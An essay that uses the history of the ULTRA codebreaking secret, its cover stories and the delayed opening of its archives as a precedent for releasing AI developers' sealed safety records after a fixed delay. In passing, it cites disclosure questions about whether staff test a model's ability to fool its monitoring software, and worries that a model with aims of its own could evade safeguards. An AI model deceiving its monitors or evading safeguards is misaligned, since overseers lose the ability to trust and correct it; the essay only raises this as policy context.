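# The ULTRA archive releases as a precedent for opening AI developers' sealed safety records

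## The question and the argument from ULTRA

ULTRA was the Allies' name in the Second World War for intelligence obtained by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, in Buckinghamshire, produced most of it by decrypting messages that German forces had enciphered on a machine called Enigma. The British government kept ULTRA secret until the 1970s. By then historians had written the standard accounts of the war, explaining its battles without knowing what intelligence the winning commanders had read.

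The companies that train the most capable AI models keep confidential files, including some on how they decided that a model was safe enough to use or sell. The ULTRA releases suggest an argument for opening those files after a delay fixed in advance, because later researchers could then correct the public record, as historians of the war did. Nobody appears to have published a proposal based on the ULTRA precedent, so the argument given here is a reconstruction.

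### Two accounts of one desert battle

Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's German and Italian troops had driven the British back to El Alamein in Egypt, and in late August 1942 he attacked the southern end of the British line. He planned to break through, swing north towards the coast and attack the defenders from behind. General Bernard Montgomery, who had taken command of the British Eighth Army that month, was ready for him around a ridge called Alam el Halfa, and Rommel gave up within days.

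In the 1960s, the British official history offered an explanation of why Montgomery was ready. The government had commissioned its authors and allowed them to see closed records. *The Mediterranean and Middle East* (Playfair, Flynn and colleagues, 1960) credited air reconnaissance. Signs of enemy movement towards the south appeared soon after the middle of August, and No. 208 Squadron flew 242 sorties that month to find out more, losing eight pilots. In this account, Montgomery and his intelligence staff "had read the signs correctly". According to a note at the front of the volume, its authors had "full access to official documents".

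New Zealand's official volume, the War History Branch's *Alam Halfa and Alamein* (1967), gave the same assurance. It said that General Horrocks, who commanded the southern corps, had forecast Rommel's route a week ahead and predicted the date to within a few days. It presented the forecast as an example of Montgomery's "purposeful leadership" and cited only unspecified intelligence reports as its source.

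Both books left out the decrypts, the readable texts of intercepted enciphered messages. Hinsley (1992) told a London audience in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that, from 17 August, the decrypts gave the British the approximate date of the attack and Rommel's exact plans. The squadron's flights and losses were real, but a reader in 1960 could not have known that Montgomery had a second, much better source.

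Bennett (1999), who had himself sent ULTRA signals from Bletchley Park to Cairo, wrote in *Historical Notes* that Montgomery worked out what Rommel would do and how to stop him two days before Rommel described the same intention to Hitler in an Enigma message. On that account, ULTRA confirmed Montgomery's guess, which is a great help to a new commander, but was not its source.

The explanation of Rommel's failure shifted in a similar way. *Alam Halfa and Alamein* attributes the failure to a lack of petrol and fighter cover. Hinsley agreed about the petrol and added that attacks on Rommel's supply ships, guided by ULTRA, had caused the shortage by destroying 41 per cent of the fuel sent to him in the second half of August. In 1977, when few of the documents were open, the historian Deutsch wrote in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* that he expected the revelations to change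 the "why" of the war's history more than the "what".

### What ULTRA was and who saw it

Enigma scrambled messages through a set of rotors and plugs whose settings changed every day, so codebreakers who had read one day's traffic still had to work out the settings for the next. Deutsch mentions a setting for a message of 26 October 1939 that they solved on 17 January 1940, too late to be of much use. By June 1942 the average delay for the German army's North African traffic had fallen to about 24 hours.

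After codebreakers broke the cipher, staff at Bletchley Park translated each decrypt and checked it against a large card index of earlier ones. Advisers from the armed services then decided who needed to see it. Heads of government received what seemed likely to concern them, and the service ministries received much more. Commanders in the field got a narrower selection through Special Liaison Units, small detachments that deciphered the signals from Bletchley Park and controlled who read them.

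According to a postwar army study in the records of the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, a specially trained officer at American headquarters in Europe received ULTRA messages, commonly four times a day. He worked in a private office, often a guarded tent or van, that only cleared staff could enter. He signed for every message and, after using it, either destroyed it or returned it to the unit that had delivered it, which then destroyed it.

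The British kept ULTRA secret during the war because the Germans could have changed Enigma if they had learned that the British were reading it. Commanders were therefore supposed to act on ULTRA only where some other source could account for what they knew. Deutsch complained that historians had often relied on the resulting cover stories without realising it. He added that the other source had usually made a real contribution too, so even with the documents it is hard to say how much each one counted.

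After the war, the reasons for secrecy changed. According to Deutsch, officials feared that the defeated countries would use ULTRA as an alibi, and that critics at home and in Moscow would accuse Britain and America of disloyalty for having kept it from their Soviet ally. They also wanted to protect techniques that still had value and to avoid prompting the Soviet Union to improve its own ciphers. Some of these reasons concern security and others have more to do with embarrassment, and anyone who proposes to open a confidential archive will meet both kinds.

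### What an AI developer publishes and what it keeps

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish a system card when they release a model. The card reports what the model can do, what tests the staff ran and what safeguards they added. The developer writes the card itself, knowing that customers, competitors and regulators will read it.

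The internal safety record behind a system card consists of the unpublished test results, risk assessments, minutes, messages and sign-offs that bear on whether the model was safe to train, use or release. Suppose a card reports that a model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in a test. The internal record might contain an earlier run with a worse score, a message from an engineer who thought the test too easy, minutes of the meeting at which managers set the release date, and the name of the person who approved it. Every sentence in the card could still be true, just as No. 208 Squadron did fly its 242 sorties.

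Some important information does not appear in system cards because it concerns models used inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions they think developers should answer about such models, including what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, how long the models run without anyone steering them, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool the software that monitors it. Developers may well have the answers on file, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues judge that policymakers and the public are badly placed to assess the risks because they cannot see this information.

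A few outsiders read some of the safety records that AI developers do not publish, but historians, journalists and rival developers' safety teams ordinarily do not. Charnock and colleagues point to laws in California and New York and a European code of practice under which developers report privately to regulators. They also describe an arrangement in which the developer Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, existing internal materials and answered its questions about the risks.

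The paper mentions several reasons developers have for keeping their safety records sealed. They fear exposing their working methods to competitors, and they fear helping an attacker, or a model with aims of its own, to get round the safeguards. They are also concerned about their reputations.

### Secret facts, sealed records and records nobody made

A secret fact, a sealed record, or the lack of any record can keep an outsider from learning why someone made a decision. People tend to call all three "secrecy", but each needs a different remedy.

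A secret fact is one whose existence outsiders do not suspect. The Allies' reading of Enigma was such a fact. Historians are used to gaps in their evidence and can allow for them when they know roughly where the gaps are. With ULTRA, Deutsch wrote, they knew little or nothing about what was missing, so they could not allow for it. People cannot request a file on a subject they have never heard of, so somebody has to disclose that the subject exists.

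A sealed record is a document that someone keeps but outsiders may not read. The National Archives' catalogue entry for British papers on the Special Liaison Units, *Special Liaison Units*, is marked "Retained Until 2004". By then the public had known about ULTRA for some thirty years, but researchers still had to wait for the papers. A rule about release can help in cases like this, where a secret is already public but the records are still sealed.

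No such rule can help where nobody wrote anything down. Hinsley could establish what information ULTRA had provided and when it had reached the commanders, but he found few accounts from the time of what they thought of it and did with it. He had to work from the orders and actions that followed. Destroying records can have the same effect. Deutsch found no ULTRA papers in the files of armies and army groups, because the field copies had gone back for burning or shredding, and he expected historians to depend on what the commanders remembered. A duty to write things down could have helped, together with a retention duty, which is a legal duty to keep a document for a set time. A retention duty does not by itself oblige anyone to publish.

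AI developers' files could involve all of these. It is common knowledge that the companies test their models and discuss the results, so most of the material in question would be sealed records. A powerful model that a company uses internally and has never announced would be a secret fact. A decision that two executives reached by telephone may have left no record to open.

### Judging by the outcome and judging by what people knew

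Historians of the war wanted to know what happened and whether the commanders had decided well. Here, a verdict means a historian's judgement of whether a decision was sound given what the decision-maker knew at the time. It is separate from the outcome, because a reckless decision can still succeed.

The ULTRA releases changed how much of Rommel's failure at Alam el Halfa can fairly be blamed on his judgement, though the account of how the battle ended is the same as it was in 1960. His plan gave his German armoured corps seven hours to cover thirty miles, at night, over mined ground that it had hardly reconnoitred. Playfair and colleagues called the timing "wildly optimistic", and that criticism stands with or without ULTRA, because Rommel knew the distance and knew about the mines. The plan also depended on surprise, which he failed to achieve. It is harder to blame him for that once one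 knows that the British had been reading his messages, which he had no reason to suspect.

Montgomery deserves more credit if he chose his plan before the decrypt arrived, as Bennett says he did, because that would show insight rather than sensible use of good information. The two possibilities are two days apart, and studying the fighting itself cannot show which is correct. Historians need a dated record of what reached him and when.

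The same holds for a company that releases an AI model. A year without serious harm does not show that the release was a sound decision, because the staff may have seen a worrying test result and been lucky. If the model does cause harm, the decision may still have been reasonable given the evidence anyone had at the time. The system card contains the company's public reasons. To judge the decision, outsiders would want dated records of the evidence and doubts that the decision-makers had when they made it.

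Even a complete record does not settle what would have happened if people had decided otherwise. Hinsley separated this question from that of ULTRA's direct influence, which the documents could show with reasonable accuracy. He called the counterfactual history of how the war would have gone without ULTRA a difficult exercise, "not to say a dubious one".

### The argument in six premises

The argument is meant to support delayed disclosure, a rule fixed in advance that a sealed record will open after a set time or event. The argument's premises are as follows.

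1. People who produced and used ULTRA made candid records at the time, and enough of those records survived.
2. When governments opened the records, historians changed their verdicts on wartime decisions.
3. Those changes were corrections and did not put new errors in place of old ones.
4. Outsiders lack comparable evidence about the safety decisions of frontier AI developers.
5. A promise to release the records later would not spoil what people write in them.
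6. Some delay is long enough to make release safe and short enough to leave it useful.

The conclusion is that requiring AI developers to release their internal safety records after a delay would let later researchers correct the public account of what the developers knew and how well they made decisions.

Several words in the premises need explaining. "Candid" means the writers put down what they believed, including doubts they would not have wanted an outsider to read. "Comparable" evidence would have to share the features that made the ULTRA papers valuable, which were that they were dated, made for use inside the organisation, and close to the decision. "Safe" covers protecting business secrets as well as protecting the public from misuse of what the files contain. Whether a release is "useful" depends on who needs it and when. A wait of thirty years, the ordinary British period for government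 files from 1968, may suit a historian but be no help to a legislator who has to decide something about AI this year.

How the argument fails depends on which premise is false. If any of the first three is false, ULTRA is a poor precedent, although one could still defend a disclosure rule on other grounds. If the fourth is false, a rule would add little. The fifth matters because staff who expect strangers to read their messages may write blander ones or telephone instead, and the archive would then contain little when it opened. If the sixth is false, no delay would be both long enough for the developers and short enough for everyone else.

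## How the ULTRA secret was kept and then opened

On 31 July 1945, twelve weeks after Germany surrendered, the Joint Intelligence Committee, the British government's main forum for intelligence questions, discussed what historians should learn about ULTRA. It warned the heads of the armed services that the existence of such intelligence "should NEVER be disclosed". By the end of 1977, anyone could read the first batches of ULTRA signals at the Public Record Office, then the national archive. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) reconstructs much of what happened in between from government files that had only recently been opened.

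### Keeping ULTRA out of print

The committee expected historians to discover the secret by comparing documents. Officials could burn British papers or lock them up, but German, Italian and Japanese records had been coming out of abandoned headquarters and embassies since the summer of 1944. Anyone who compared German orders with British ones would see that the British had often reacted faster than a spy's report could have travelled. Aldrich gives Rommel's moves in the desert and Montgomery's responses as an obvious example.

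Because silence would not be enough, the London Signals Intelligence Board, the highest British authority on codebreaking, arranged in July 1945 for the public to get a detailed and authoritative history of the war with ULTRA left out. The government would tell its official historians about ULTRA and order them not to reveal it. A separate body would check their drafts, along with the memoirs of senior people who had known about it. The historians had to sign a document that specifically mentioned hiding this source. Michael Howard, who later wrote part of the official history of intelligence, went through the procedure in 1958.

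It is less clear how many of the official historians knew about ULTRA. In a 1988 review article, *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*, Campbell repeats Sir David Hunt's remark that most of those who wrote the volumes on strategy and campaigns were not "in the know". The official account of Alam el Halfa attributed Montgomery's readiness to air reconnaissance, but its writers may have been hiding the decrypts or may never have heard of them.

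Keeping ULTRA out of memoirs took tact. In June 1948 the head of SIS, the foreign intelligence service also known as MI6, had dinner with Churchill, who was writing his account of the war. Churchill was already willing to leave out ULTRA, but he wanted to print his telegrams to Stalin and Roosevelt word for word. The codebreakers at GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, feared that the exact wording would help the Soviet Union break other British messages sent on the same day. Churchill was unimpressed by the argument but agreed to paraphrase. Other governments also kept the secret. In March 1948 the chairman of New Zealand's signals intelligence committee had assured London that his country was following the same line, and New Zealand's volume on Alam Halfa still left ULTRA out nineteen years later.

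Ewen Montagu, a naval intelligence officer, wrote both a secret and a public account of Operation Mincemeat, which he had overseen. In the operation, the British put a dead body carrying false plans into the sea off Spain for the Germans to find. In a secret history for MI5, the domestic security service, Montagu stressed that ULTRA had shown that the Germans believed the plans. Then Duff Cooper, a former minister, revealed the operation in a novel, and Montagu badgered officials until they let him tell the story himself. His 1953 book, *The Man Who Never Was*, did not mention ULTRA and made Mincemeat look like a wild one-off, although it was part of an organised programme of deception. The argument from ULTRA relies on people being franker in accounts they expect to stay closed, as Montagu was.

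Some historians suspected that governments were managing them. Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge professor, published an essay on official history in 1949 and expanded it in 1951. He warned that governments try to press on the historian "the key to all the drawers but one", while spreading the belief that the last one holds no important secret. He thought a historian who discovered what was in it would probably have found something significant.

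Aldrich reads this as a comment on ULTRA, which he thinks Butterfield probably knew about. In *The Control of the Past* (2021), Salmon calls that reading "wide of the mark" and argues from Butterfield's papers that he was worried about the editing of captured German diplomatic documents. Salmon's evidence is stronger, since Aldrich offers little beyond Butterfield's good connections. Either way, the historian Butterfield describes is better off than the historians of the war were, because he at least knows which records are closed to him.

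Some hints of the secret were public. The Americans revealed in 1946, during their inquiry into Pearl Harbor, that they had broken Japanese diplomatic codes, and the British government worried that somebody would ask about German ones. A Polish book of 1967 described how Polish mathematicians had solved Enigma before the war, but few people in the West read it. Deutsch recalled that David Kahn's huge history of codebreaking, published the same year, listed no Western success against Enigma. When Donald McLachlan, a former naval intelligence officer, wrote about his old department in 1968, officials made him remove every reference to ULTRA, and his book came out with asterisks marking the deletions.

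### What the thirty-year rule did

Britain's thirty-year rule did not open the ULTRA decrypts, although the timing might suggest it did. The war ended in 1945, and the first British book about ULTRA appeared in 1974.

In 1958, Parliament first gave the public a general right to see government records once they were fifty years old. The *Public Records Act 1967*, in force from 1 January 1968, cut the wait to thirty years, counted from the January after a document was written. According to The National Archives' *History of the Public Records Acts*, the government then opened the records of the whole war together at the start of 1972. Under the thirty-year rule, papers from 1941 were due that month, but papers from 1945 were not due until 1976. The 1941 decrypts stayed closed for another five years, even though they were as old as the other papers from that year.

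The ULTRA records could stay closed because the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for public records, had the power to extend the closure of particular papers. In January 1967 the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that this power would survive the change to a thirty-year closure period. He listed papers affecting the security of the state among the candidates for longer closure (Hansard, 1967).

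The rule did make the secret harder to keep. Aldrich found that officials planned to reveal ULTRA deliberately, through a limited release of codebreaking records after the opening of 1972. In 1970 Wilson warned Edward Heath, the leader of the opposition, that a complete ban on intelligence history would be much harder to maintain once the wartime records were open. The officials who prepared the files for 1972 also missed stray references to "Most Secret Source" and to "Boniface", an imaginary agent whom the British had invented to account for the decrypts. Campbell notes that readers came across these references. Nobody outside the secret could make sense of them until 1974.

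The United States had a stricter rule on paper, but its deadline was of little help until someone had reviewed the records. Under a 1972 presidential order, government documents at least thirty years old would be declassified automatically after December 1975, unless the head of a department personally certified that release would harm national security or endanger somebody's life. The NSA estimated in an internal article that it had to read roughly ten to twenty million records. It could not meet the deadline, and the Secretary of Defense gave it until December 1980. The agency had begun with two part-time reviewers, both retired employees rehired because hardly anyone still on staff understood the wartime material.

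### Dick White's "what" and "how"

The decision to tell the story came largely from Burke Trend, who advised the Prime Minister as Cabinet Secretary, and Dick White, who had run SIS until he became the government's intelligence co-ordinator in 1968. That year Kim Philby, an SIS officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and fled to Moscow, published memoirs that made his former colleagues look like bunglers. Trend and White thought an accurate account of how intelligence had helped win the war would repair some of the damage.

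At a meeting on 26 February 1969, Trend gave the heads of the secret services two options. The government could keep dealing with each outsider's book as it appeared and let the public build up a picture that was often wrong, or it could sponsor an official history based on the closed records. One advantage he listed was that a published history would allow "a more restrictive line" when other people asked to see the records.

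The secret services were wary of a history. GCHQ feared that it would make the public want to know more, and might draw attention to GCHQ's existence by mentioning people who had stayed on after the war. MI5 and SIS worried about the names of agents. All three wondered whether there might be two histories, a short one that would read well and make a good impression, and a weightier one that would stay secret and be "of real value for the intelligence community". These would have been much like an AI developer's system card and the internal record behind it. The services also doubted that the full wartime story would flatter anyone, since it would show many uncoordinated organisations.

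White answered by distinguishing a history of "what" from a history of "how". A "what" history would cover the people who received intelligence. It could report, for example, that from 17 August 1942 the British knew roughly when Rommel would attack, and follow what Montgomery did about it. A "how" history would explain the weaknesses that had let the codebreakers into Enigma and the machines they had used. It would cover sources and methods, which the services wanted to keep closed so that they could go on using them.

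Wilson agreed in July 1969 to a "what" history but left open whether to publish it. Heath consulted the former Prime Ministers Anthony Eden and Harold Macmillan, and all three had serious doubts. They would accept publication only if the book left out sources and techniques, and they could not see how anyone would write it that way. Trend replied that the book would concentrate on the users of intelligence and give partly anonymous references. Heath, by then Prime Minister, let the project go ahead after meeting White on 19 February 1971.

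During the same months, Trend was dealing with another wartime secret quite differently. The Special Operations Executive (SOE) had organised sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, and the government had commissioned M.R.D. Foot to write a history of its work in France as a trial for further volumes. Historians admired the book, published in 1966, but it named and judged people, and two legal actions followed, costing about £10,000. In September 1969 a meeting under Trend agreed that there should "never again" be an official publication on that model.

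So the same officials continued with the history that was likely to reflect well on the secret services and shelved the ones likely to cause more embarrassment. This limits ULTRA's value as a precedent. Outsiders most need to see the records that embarrass the people who hold them, and officials would have had less reason to tell the ULTRA story if it had been one of failure.

### Leaks, rivals and the release of the decrypts

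While the official history was getting under way, insiders began to publish. J.C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, had chaired the wartime committee that ran captured German spies as double agents. He had written a secret report on its work in 1945 and now wanted to publish it. MI5 and SIS wanted to prosecute him, but the Foreign Secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, whom Masterman had taught at Oxford, refused to "lock up the best amateur spin bowler in England", as he later put it. Campbell adds that Masterman had arranged to publish in the United States, out of reach of the Official Secrets Act. *The Double-Cross System* came out in 1972 without mentioning ULTRA, but a careful reader might have asked how the British were so sure that the Germans believed the double agents.

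F.W. Winterbotham, an air force officer who had been in charge of distributing ULTRA to commanders, broke the silence with *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. He wrote from memory and got a good deal wrong. The government chose not to stop him, and historians have given several reasons. Rohwer, in *Der Einfluss der alliierten Funkaufklärung auf den Verlauf des Zweiten Weltkrieges*, written in 1979, thought that a 1973 book by the French general Gustave Bertrand had prompted the permission. Bertrand had worked with the Poles on Enigma and described the solution in detail, though hardly anyone in Britain or America noticed. Aldrich points to Anthony Cave Brown, a journalist well advanced on his own book about ULTRA and deception. A Cabinet Office official had written in 1966 that Cave Brown needed "to be watched like a hawk". Another reason was the continuing wish to counter Philby.

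The secret may also have been losing its practical value. After the war a number of countries, many in Africa, kept using Enigma and similar machines for diplomatic messages, which Britain and America kept reading. By the 1970s the machines were wearing out and their owners were replacing them, so there was less to lose by admitting that Enigma was insecure. Aldrich took this explanation from a 2002 conference talk by Kahn. It is plausible, but a talk given nearly thirty years later is weak evidence of what ministers had in mind.

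Tordella, a former deputy director of the NSA, thought Winterbotham's book should not have been published. He explained why in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a secret review that the CIA released in 1996. He was less concerned about old Enigma machines than about what foreign governments would infer from the story. If they learned how good the Allied codebreakers had been in the 1940s and allowed for modern computers, "several lucrative targets" might change the systems they were using.

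Sources disagree about when the British government decided to release the decrypts. *The Rush to Transparency* (Schaefer, 2024) dates the decision to release nearly all of them, along with the reports based on them, to 1974. It treats this as separate from two other British decisions, which were to approve the official history in 1971, after it was proposed in 1969, and to acquiesce in Winterbotham's book in 1974. Rohwer dates the release decision to early 1976. In his account, former colleagues' quarrel in the newspapers over Winterbotham's mistakes led the British government, and then the American one, to open the surviving papers after a further security review. The two dates are compatible if ministers agreed in principle in 1974 and made the final decision after officials had checked the files, though neither source says so. Rohwer, who wrote soon afterwards from outside government,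 may also have dated the decision from when outsiders learned of it.

The releases began in May 1977. They consisted of Bletchley Park's messages passing translated naval decrypts to the Admiralty, and its signals to army and air force commands reporting what German messages contained. By March 1979 the releases filled 572 volumes, with almost 420,000 items. Bennett, who had sent some of these signals during the war, was the first reader to enter the archive's new building at Kew when it opened in October 1977.

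The people who had produced the documents were still not free to talk about them. In November 1977 a defence minister told Parliament that releasing one group of naval veterans from their obligations was "a complex question" (Hansard 1977). Two months later the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, applied White's distinction to everyone. Veterans could now say that they had worked on decrypts and describe how commanders had used them. Details of how the British had obtained the material stayed secret, and the Lord Chancellor approved keeping the records of it closed. Owen added that the same principles would apply to the official history if the government published it (Hansard 1978).

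The distinction hampers historians, because a verdict on a commander sometimes depends on the "how". Tordella pointed out that there was always more German traffic than the codebreakers could handle, so somebody had to choose what to work on. The decrypts were also full of abbreviations and allusions that took long study to understand. If a warning never reached a general, a historian would want to know whether the British had failed to intercept the message, had not broken that day's setting, or had read it and missed the point. Much of the evidence for deciding between these would be in the technical files, which remained closed.

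### The official history and the volumes held back

The first volume of *British Intelligence in the Second World War* appeared in 1979, and the last in 1990. Hinsley, who led the project, had joined Bletchley Park as a third-year undergraduate in 1939. The government had learned from its trouble with Foot, who had to request SOE files from a distance and could not speak to many of the survivors. This time it appointed a team, gave it access to all the material, and checked the text before publication. The volumes did not name individuals. Historians received them well, but those without Hinsley's access could not look up the closed files he relied on and, as Campbell put it, had to make do with what had been released and with Hinsley.

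James Callaghan's government approved publication, although Margaret Thatcher had disliked the idea from the start. As leader of the opposition, she wrote to Callaghan that her legal training had taught her a good rule: "never admit anything unless you have to". The International Spy Museum's *Never admit anything unless you have to* (2014), by the historian Christopher Moran, quotes the letter.

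Once in office, Thatcher (1980) told Callaghan that the texts of volumes 4 and 5 of the series, on counter-intelligence and strategic deception, would go into "cold storage". She argued that the books would give people already curious about the secret services material for demanding disclosures about current work. She did not argue that the wartime facts were dangerous. Aldrich writes that she forbade any further volumes, but her letter concerns only these two, and Hinsley's volumes on strategy and operations continued to appear.

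Thatcher gave Parliament a vaguer account. In December 1983 she said that the deception volume, by Michael Howard, was "in preparation", and that its publication date depended partly on finishing it and partly on avoiding damage to current intelligence (Hansard, 1983). In February 1984 she told the same questioner that Howard's completed text had been available since late 1981 and that officials were still evaluating it, but she did not mention the 1980 decision (Hansard, 1984). Both volumes came out almost a decade late. The Downing Street file on the official history opened only in December 2017 (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *PREM19/3785*, 2017).

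### Files that opened late

Other papers stayed closed because of weeding, in which officials remove or destroy documents before an archive opens. Some of the reasons were unrelated to ciphers. Governments kept up a convention that SIS did not exist in peacetime, so officials withheld papers that referred to it. One was a prewar memorandum by Carl Goerdeler, a German opponent of Hitler. The Cabinet Office did not consider it sensitive, but officials had withheld it because of marginal references to the head of SIS at the time. Thatcher (1979) told Michael Latham, an MP who had asked about it, that the previous government had relaxed the convention and that the memorandum would be released in due course.

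Latham had also passed on a complaint from a woman who had worked at Bletchley Park. Staff there had typed the decrypts and bound them daily into what they called the "German Books". She said the books were still closed and that historians had only the signals sent to commands, with practically nothing on the Russian or Yugoslav fronts. Thatcher replied that about half a million wartime reports were now open and that the rest would follow as soon as possible, except any that still needed protection.

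The technical files took longest to open. Campbell wrote that every official file on the wartime codebreakers' methods was still classified in 1988. Gordon Welchman, who had run Hut 6, the section that broke German army and air force Enigma, had to write his 1982 book about it from memory. The National Archives' catalogue marks *Army and Air Force Enigma Processing Section Hut 6 weekly reports*, a set of reports from the summer of 1944, "Retained Until 2007".

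The end of the Cold War led to much larger releases. *Reports show fruits of cracking Enigma code* (Ward, 1994) describes the release in May 1994 of 2,511 files, including the reports that messengers rushed to Churchill every day from 1943 to 1945 and took back once he had read them. The pages Churchill had initialled became available nearly seventeen years after the archive at Kew opened in 1977. GCHQ released reports based on German army and air force decrypts in January 1996. The NSA released 1.3 million pages on wartime codebreaking, also in 1996, according to *What's the Use of Cryptologic History?* (Budiansky, 2010). Budiansky, who used them for a history of Allied codebreaking, complained that almost everything from after 1945 was still closed.

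Records that scholars had already read could also be withdrawn. Sir John Slessor, a wartime air commander, had kept copies of official documents among his own papers, and they went to the Royal Air Force Museum, where scholars read them in the mid-1980s. A few years later the Ministry of Defence noticed, took the papers away and weeded them before they went to the Public Record Office.

### Records that no longer exist

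Some of the evidence was destroyed before anyone argued about opening it. Commanders' staffs had burned their field copies or sent them back for burning, and Bletchley Park itself destroyed a great deal. When an MP asked in 1996 what had become of the original decrypts of German army and air force messages, the Foreign Secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, answered that in many cases staff had destroyed them when they issued the reports based on them, or soon after, and that the Public Record Office did not want the few that were left (Hansard, 1996). Historians can therefore read what Bletchley Park reported, but they often cannot check a report against the decrypt behind it.

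Weeders destroyed more records. Campbell cites two official historians, Stephen Roskill and Michael Howard, who wrote to *The Times* in May 1977 about losses at the hands of the Ministry of Defence. He had also heard, but was not certain, that the losses included the card index on which Britain's experts on the German air force had relied. If the index was destroyed, historians lost the tool analysts had used to connect one fragment with another, and half a million separate messages are much harder to interpret without it.

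Officials could destroy a file for quite ordinary reasons. In March 1978 the government explained what had happened to a non-ULTRA file from Allied Force Headquarters about people whom the Allies had repatriated (Hansard, 1978). Officials had authorised its destruction because it contributed only administrative details and lists of names. Yet the names were personally sensitive, so the British asked the Americans, who had a copy, not to release it while the thirty-year rule still applied. The records about opening the archives also have gaps. The National Archives' catalogue entry for a Treasury file of 1969 to 1973 on the thirty-year rule and the release of the wartime records, *Public Records Act 1967*, reads "Missing at transfer".

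### How far premise 1 holds

The first premise is that people made candid records and that enough of those records survived. This is much truer of the people who produced ULTRA than of those who used it. Hundreds of thousands of signals from Bletchley Park survive, and historians can use them to establish what a command was told and when.

The signals mostly record what the Germans were saying, and show only indirectly what British commanders thought about it. Ward found very few of Churchill's reactions recorded in his own file. One is on a German circular of April 1944, which predicted that he and his Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, would soon have to resign. Churchill wrote "Amusing" underneath, and that Eden ought to see it. Historians have had to look for doubts and disagreements in the secret internal histories, such as Montagu's, and in what people remembered thirty years later. The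 premise therefore holds in a weaker form. There was enough evidence to show what information decision-makers had, but often too little to show how they weighed it.

The analysts who wrote ULTRA signals in 1942 did not expect a historian to read them in 1977, and the people who wrote the secret histories of 1945 worked under a policy that the source should never be disclosed. The archive is therefore good evidence that people will write frankly when they expect outsiders never to see the result. But nobody at Bletchley Park worked under a rule that fixed a date for opening the files, so the archive cannot show how they would have written under one.

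## How accounts of the war's campaigns changed

The ULTRA signals, opened in 1977, changed historians' explanations of the war's main campaigns but not their long-standing agreement about who had won them. By 1988, according to Campbell, most historians thought ULTRA had been decisive in Egypt in the summer of 1942, in the Atlantic, and in the deception that covered the Normandy landings. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

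### North Africa and Rommel's supplies

Rommel's army depended on ships crossing the Mediterranean, and historians knew before the ULTRA releases that many of them had been sunk. In 1960 Playfair and colleagues put the sinkings "at the root of all his shortages". They reported that, for the attack at Alam el Halfa, the Italian high command sent seven ships with 10,000 tons of fuel, half of it for the German air force, and that four of the ships sank. They credited the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force, but could not mention the decrypts used to direct submarines and aircraft to the ships.

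Most of those decrypts were of shipping messages in an Italian machine cipher that Bletchley Park broke at the end of June 1941. Hinsley put the yield at 600 decrypts that July and 4,000 in July 1942. Deutsch wrote that in most cases the British knew when a tanker would sail and by what route. Before and during the British offensive of November 1941, losses rose from 20 to 50 per cent of the ships that sailed. In the second half of August 1942 Rommel lost 33 per cent of all cargo and 41 per cent of his fuel, and the fuel loss helped to end the battle at Alam el Halfa. In October he lost 45 per cent of his cargo.

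The decrypts were useful only while the British had ships and aircraft within reach of the convoys. In the winter of 1941 to 1942 Germany sent aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean and neutralised Malta, the island from which the British had been attacking the convoys. Bletchley Park went on reading the shipping messages, but Hinsley thought the loss of the base cancelled out their value.

Later historians have questioned how many of the sinkings ULTRA caused. O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013), in *The Other Ultra*, examined the two months before Alam el Halfa and concluded that Hinsley had overstated ULTRA's effect by counting some sinkings that had nothing to do with codebreaking, or with traffic to Africa. They also found that Italian naval codebreakers often read low-grade signals from British aircraft in less than an hour, so that Italian headquarters could respond almost at once. They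 add that the British did not know this during the war, so historians could hardly have learned it from British intelligence files. Rommel was short of fuel by any account, but the 41 per cent covers all his losses, whether or not ULTRA caused them.

ULTRA's contribution to the British plan at Alam el Halfa is also unclear. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* (1978), wrote that what Montgomery had learned from it "dominated" his plans, whereas Bennett wrote that Montgomery chose his plan before the decisive decrypt arrived. Part of the plan was older still, since Auchinleck, who commanded in the desert until August, had first picked out the Alam el Halfa ridge as a place to defend, according to Playfair and colleagues.

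By the time Montgomery attacked at El Alamein in October, he was receiving a continuous stream of ULTRA, but Hinsley thought it mattered less there than the British superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. Reviewing Bennett's *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945* in the London Review of Books, he contrasted this with the summer, when Auchinleck had the weaker army and "a thin trickle of Ultra was crucial" in keeping Rommel out of Cairo. He did not claim that, as a general rule, intelligence helps the weaker side most. The British had plenty of ULTRA about the German forces in Yugoslavia, for example, but no army there to use it.

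### Montgomery, Auchinleck and Rommel

In 1977 Deutsch expected that the more historians attributed to ULTRA, the better they would think of the German commanders and the worse of the Allied ones. He added that Montgomery had foreseen this and resented sharing knowledge of ULTRA's help, even with Churchill.

The ULTRA releases hurt Montgomery's reputation over both Alam el Halfa and the aftermath of El Alamein. Hinsley wondered how the Eighth Army, with so much ULTRA, had failed to cut off Rommel's retreat after the second battle. Before the releases, a reader might have attributed the escape to the ordinary confusion of a pursuit.

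Auchinleck stopped Rommel at El Alamein in July 1942, and Churchill dismissed him the next month. Auchinleck said at the time that without ULTRA Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo", and Hinsley's study of the retreat and the July fighting supports this. This takes away some of Auchinleck's credit for the defence, but the decrypts also help to explain why Churchill dismissed him. According to Deutsch, Churchill read Rommel's complaints about shortages of men and supplies and could not understand why his own generals hesitated. Churchill did not allow for how much Rommel could do with little, and he lost confidence first in Wavell, Auchinleck's predecessor, and then in Auchinleck.

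Playfair and colleagues wrote that the July 1942 fighting brought the enemy advance to a standstill, and that "it would be wrong to underrate its importance". *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein*, a 2022 essay in New Lines Magazine, therefore exaggerates how badly earlier writers had treated the fighting when it calls July 1942 Auchinleck's "unrecognized victory". But Playfair and colleagues could not tell their readers how much Auchinleck knew about the army he was facing.

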